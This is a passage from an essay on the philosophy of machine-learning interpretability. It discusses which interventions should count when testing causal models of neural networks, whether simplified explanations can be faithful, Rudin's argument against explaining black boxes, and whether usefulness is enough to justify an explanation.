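To avoid the circularity, we have to give up at least one rule. One option is to drop the first rule and count only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. A model can then fail, because some results fit no perfect intervention. But an action that sets one variable perfectly and shifts another imperfectly can also count against a model that would otherwise describe the system well.

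There is little room for this dispute over a network's individual activations, because writing a number into memory is a well-defined action. The dispute returns for high-level variables such as total cholesterol, an example Jørgensen and colleagues use. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, so a drug can raise it by raising either one. If the two affect the heart differently, "raising total cholesterol" has no single effect. Similarly, many changes to a layer could count as making its sentiment more positive. Distributed alignment search chooses among these changes by looking for those that have the predicted effect. If researchers then dismissed every failed swap as a bad intervention, they would be reasoning like Sofia. They can avoid this by fixing the alignment map before testing it on new inputs, and counting every failure.

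### Whether a simplified account can be faithful

An account that people can understand has to leave things out and may be false in detail, as many scientific accounts are. For example, Méloux and colleagues use a simulated gas whose particles attract and repel one another, and the accepted explanations include the ideal gas law, which treats particles as points that don't interact. The law still predicts how the pressure of a thin gas changes when someone heats or compresses it. A defender of simplified explanations can argue that an account of a network may likewise be faithful if it gets the important dependencies right.

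Critics can reply that physicists know when the gas law breaks down, whereas people who rely on an explanation of a network usually don't know when that explanation breaks down. The omitted details may matter most in the cases where someone needs an explanation. The unit-conversion account of how models compare lengths had this weakness. The best defense is to include the limits in the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws on the philosopher Angela Potochnik for the view that the right description depends on its purpose. But once researchers have chosen the questions, they can measure how often an explanation gives wrong answers. A simplified account can be faithful for some questions and not for others, provided someone has measured its errors on the cases that matter and not only on average.

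### Whether to explain black boxes at all

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. One argument for this is that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere, and users who can't tell where don't know when to trust the explanation. With an interpretable model, they wouldn't need a separate explanation. Caruana's pneumonia model supports this argument, since making it readable didn't reduce its accuracy and let doctors correct the asthma term.

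The best reply is that developers can't always choose an interpretable model. Nobody has built one that can do everything a large language model does, and people who already depend on large language models need to know how they work. An explanation can also be right about one step of a computation without reproducing the rest, and interventions can test that step. A readable model can still be wrong about the world, as the asthma term showed. These points don't justify using a black box where an interpretable model works equally well, because explaining the black box adds a source of error that developers could have avoided.

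### Whether usefulness is enough

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. According to Joshi and colleagues, they think researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and worry less about whether they have found the model's true concepts. Pragmatists can cite some successes. Concepts from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better, and researchers can use directions in a language model's activations to make it refuse requests.

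Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Researchers can expect that only if they have reason to rule out other explanations that would pass the test but fail later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism but adds that tests of usefulness also need controls, because a method might do equally well on a random network.

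A pragmatist can answer both objections by testing the method, with controls, in the conditions where people will use it. If a direction reliably prevents harmful replies there, its users may not need to know whether it is the model's own concept of refusal. This is a good defence of the method as a tool, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting system, for example, helped users although it had nothing to do with how the model worked. A defendant who asks why a program rated them a high risk needs a true answer about the program, even if a made-up answer would lead judges to better decisions on average.
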